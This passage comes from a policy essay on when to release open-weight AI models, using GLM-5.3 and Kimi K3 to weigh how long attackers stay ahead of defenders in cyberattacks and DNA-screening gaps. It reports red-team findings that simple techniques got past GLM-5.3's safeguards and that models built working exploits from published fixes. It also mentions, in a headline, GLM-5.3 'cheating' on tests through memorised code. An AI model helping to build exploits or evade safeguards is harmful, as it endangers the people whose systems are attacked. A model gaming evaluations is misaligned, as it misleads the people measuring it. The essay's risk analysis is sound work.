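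The high initial cost of elicitation delays the first attackers. But anyone who has paid it can share or sell the set-up, and everyone else then starts with an initial cost close to zero.

### How soon an equal model appears

The value of b depends on who is deciding. If a company with a leading closed model considers publishing it, b is roughly the whole lag between closed and open models. AISI estimates this lag at four to seven months for cyberattacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure based on Epoch AI's index, on which GLM-5.3 is the strongest open model. AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities, so b for biology could be quite different.

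For a company that already leads among open models, b is the time until the next open developer catches up. In 2026 that time was much shorter. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3 by 27 July, about six weeks after GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 followed a month later, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November.

UK AISI and the US institute CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before its weights came out (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, it reached step 17 of AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. But when tested on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed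 to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the leading models did so on 20 on average. An open model can therefore catch up on one kind of attack while it is still far behind on another, and b differs between them.

Z.ai's decision about GLM-5.3 is a rough example. d was half a month, counting from the model's announcement on 14 August. If the model was already over the harmful level, z was zero. Ament and colleagues thought that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be even better at attacks like theirs, which would put b at about 2.7 months. Defences would not have been ready by then, so the release added about 2.2 months of exposure, and would have added 2.7 without the two-week delay. If Moonshot's attempt to limit its model's hacking ability worked better than the early scores suggest, b was longer and the release added more exposure.

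Because b is short only while the leading open developers keep publishing quickly, a short b does not show that restraint is pointless, though some people conclude that it does. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who argues that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models.

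### From a discovered flaw to a repaired machine

Closing a security hole means finding it, writing a fix, shipping the fix and getting owners to install it. AI has helped most visibly with the first step, as in the 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing. Those discoveries protect people only after the fixes are written, shipped and installed. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, a programmer's appeal to the software industry, argues that leading models can find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that the hard part is deploying the fixes.

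Fixes can even help attackers. When an open-source program's developers publish a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Attackers can then exploit it until the fix reaches users, a delay called the patch gap. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, it built 8 attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer.

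Ament and colleagues then showed that an open model could exploit the patch gap too. For each version of Firefox, they gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when that version came out, and allowed it up to 48 hours to find an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A person only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on that person's computer.

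The fixes alone didn't give the model enough to attack the most recent versions, because Firefox's other protections still blocked it. It had to combine the published flaw with an undisclosed one. The researchers reported this second flaw to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla released a fix on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computation, although the researchers don't think this proves that Chrome would resist better prompts or a stronger model.

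Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which is very fast for the software industry but may still be too slow. If fixes become public evenly through the week and ship in the next update, about 93% of them are public for more than 12 hours before they ship, and 71% for more than 48 hours. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to the main release sooner. They also advise against publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws.

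Owners usually take much longer than a week to install a fix. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. About 8% were still open after a year. Halving every 55 days would have left only 1%, so the slowest owners are much slower than is typical.

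The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, even though Microsoft had published the fix for supported versions of Windows 59 days earlier.

This pattern can make a short delay more valuable. Suppose defenders learn of a set of flaws on the day of the decision and the share of unrepaired machines halves every two months. With z at 2 and b at 6, an immediate release adds the equivalent of 1.08 months with every machine exposed. A two-week delay cuts this by 21%, to 0.85 months, compared with a cut of only 12.5% in the simpler calculation. The first weeks of delay prevent the most exposure because the most machines are vulnerable then. The delay helps this much only if defenders know what to repair and have the fixes.

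Rushed fixes can do damage themselves. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, blame botched upgrades for some recent outages that the public noticed. They cite a halt to US air traffic after a router upgrade and a reported failure at the NSA, and they expect more outages as AI models write changes faster than people can review them. A company that takes an important system offline to repair it may also do itself more damage than an attacker would have done. These risks limit how far defenders can shorten y by working faster.

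### Who gains more from the same model

Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested its models' most advanced hacking abilities, is more hopeful about defence. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and control the software, which they can check with AI before releasing it. It also argues that defenders have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team of attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional means. Saxe adds that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for years without transforming crime.

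These are good reasons to expect that defenders can come out ahead eventually, but weaker reasons to expect them to be ready by a particular month. Saxe acknowledges that the outcome depends on who adopts the tools, how, and how fast. Big companies with many chips will adopt them quickly. More chips won't help a town council or a small clinic that has nobody to install the updates.

Saxe also thinks that attackers can make open models more useful than closed ones by removing their safety training and fine-tuning them for attacks. ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, which introduces an interview with Saxe, describes the prospect of governments post-training models such as GLM and Kimi into "billion-dollar cyber weapons". Saxe still wants American companies to publish more weights, because abandoning the open market to others would be very risky. Someone who accepts both points should care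 a great deal about y, since on this view these weapons will be built even if American companies withhold their models.

Defences other than patches can protect a system sooner. For example, an organisation can restrict access to a vulnerable website within hours, while a patch can take months. But nobody can keep a website or a hospital network partly closed for a year. Such defences also work for only a few flaws at a time, and a capable model may find hundreds.

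### Screening DNA orders

In biology, one of the main defences is to stop a dangerous design from becoming a real organism. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, do this voluntarily. The group estimates that they account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

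Screening by 80% of DNA suppliers gives much less than 80% of the protection, because a determined attacker can order from one that doesn't screen. By contrast, a company that repairs its own servers makes them safer whatever other companies do. Screening is ready as a defence only when nearly all suppliers take part and their screening works, so y depends on the slowest supplier.

Tests have found weaknesses even at DNA suppliers that screen their orders. In work described in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an upgrade, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Defenders can therefore respond to a new kind of attack, but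 this upgrade took the researchers and software makers months of confidential work, and they had found the problem before an attacker used it.

US rules have been slow to close the gaps. A 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover private buyers. In May 2025, an executive order directed officials to revise it.

If screening fails, other defences begin only after an outbreak. The first authorised COVID-19 vaccine from a Western developer came 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. An AI developer can't count such a period as preparation time, because people are already falling ill when it starts. For a model that substantially helps with biological weapons, y may therefore be years, and E will depend almost entirely on b.

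### What followed GLM-5.3

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August after a two-week delay. On 17 September CAISI judged it the most capable open model so far for cyberattacks. On 29 September Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques had got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious people could do, but acknowledged that the model could also help defenders.

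Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

In October, the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring an attack with several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. The model moved between machines inside simulated networks, and wrote and repaired its own tools. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that it still trailed the leading models.

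Irregular also found evidence that some tests can overstate how good a model is at finding flaws. In a separate exercise, its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorised the original program can spot a planted flaw by looking for what has changed, but this wouldn't help it find a real flaw that had been in the program all along.

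Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, which agrees with Z.ai's scores.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. Nanos and colleagues expect AI companies to earn more than $50 billion from cyber defence in 2027, and write that these companies are "creating the disease, and selling the vaccine". *A year to fix security* notes the same motive but agrees with Anthropic about GLM-5.3. Evidence also comes from two governments, Irregular and Epoch AI, which all found strong or sharply improved abilities.

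The size of the remaining lag is less certain. Barry's estimate of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, which preceded Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos Preview, which implies a lag of under five months. Anthropic's test covers building attacks, while Barry's index combines results from several tests, so a defender worried about newly built attacks should plan for the shorter lag.

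### What the lack of known attacks can show

On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that the warnings had been exaggerated. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. In his view, there would have been more incidents, but the release would have sped up existing trends rather than suddenly changed the risk.

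Lambert was answering strong predictions. In April, for example, the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. If Wiblin meant an immediate collapse of essential services, the quiet September would be strong evidence against his prediction, because people would notice such a collapse whether or not they knew which model had caused it.

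For smaller attacks, the evidence is much weaker. A person who runs GLM-5.3 on private computers leaves no record with a host. Victims usually can't see the software used to plan a break-in, and some don't notice the break-in itself for a long time. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, attackers began sending out a corrupted software update in March 2020, and nobody discovered it until December.

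Suppose, using invented rates, that criminals carried out ten serious attacks a month with GLM-5.3, and that investigators publicly traced one in ten of them to the model by 6 October. We would expect about 1.3 traced attacks over the 39 days since Z.ai announced the weights, and the chance of seeing none would still be more than a quarter. The absence of publicly traced attacks is therefore compatible with a lot of harm, but also with almost nobody having used the model for serious attacks.

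It is also hard to infer from September what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Project Glasswing's partners had spent 20 weeks looking for flaws. If Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, attackers could have used the same ability on software that nobody had yet checked this way. A quiet September may be evidence that the preparation worked.

The question became harder in late October, when so many serious flaws became public that people began to speak of "Black October". The flaws were in the programming language PHP, the software-development platform GitLab and elsewhere. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier argument but is "nervous about it". Lambert concedes that "fine" was probably the wrong word for a period in which the industry has to make expensive changes to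 how it works with software.

Lambert's remaining argument is that an attack needs several things to go right. For example, someone who uses the Firefox flaws still has to set up a website and get victims to visit it. In its study of published fixes, Anthropic agrees that finding targets, delivering the attack and avoiding detection all take time, but adds that building the attack has historically been the step most limited by scarce expertise. If that is right, a model that removes this limit could greatly increase the number of attacks, even if the other steps stay as hard as before. If the other steps limit attackers just as much, the increase will be smaller and may come only when AI agents can do those steps too.

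Later incidents haven't settled the matter. Nanos and colleagues list the theft of $6.34 billion in assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, a breach of a US Air Force cloud service and break-ins at several software companies, without linking any of them to a particular AI model. The break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October have a reported link to an open model from DeepSeek, not to GLM-5.3. A count restricted to GLM-5.3 would miss them, although they matter just as much for a decision about open weights.

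The first weeks are also weak evidence of how much harm GLM-5.3 will eventually do. The Epoch AI team needed time and more than $100,000 before its attacks became cheap, and criminals may need longer. A government that post-trains the model for espionage would take longer still and try hard to stay hidden. Defenders will keep repairing the flaws that today's methods can find. Whether the model becomes more or less harmful over the next year depends on whether attackers or defenders move faster, and nobody yet publishes regular measurements of both.
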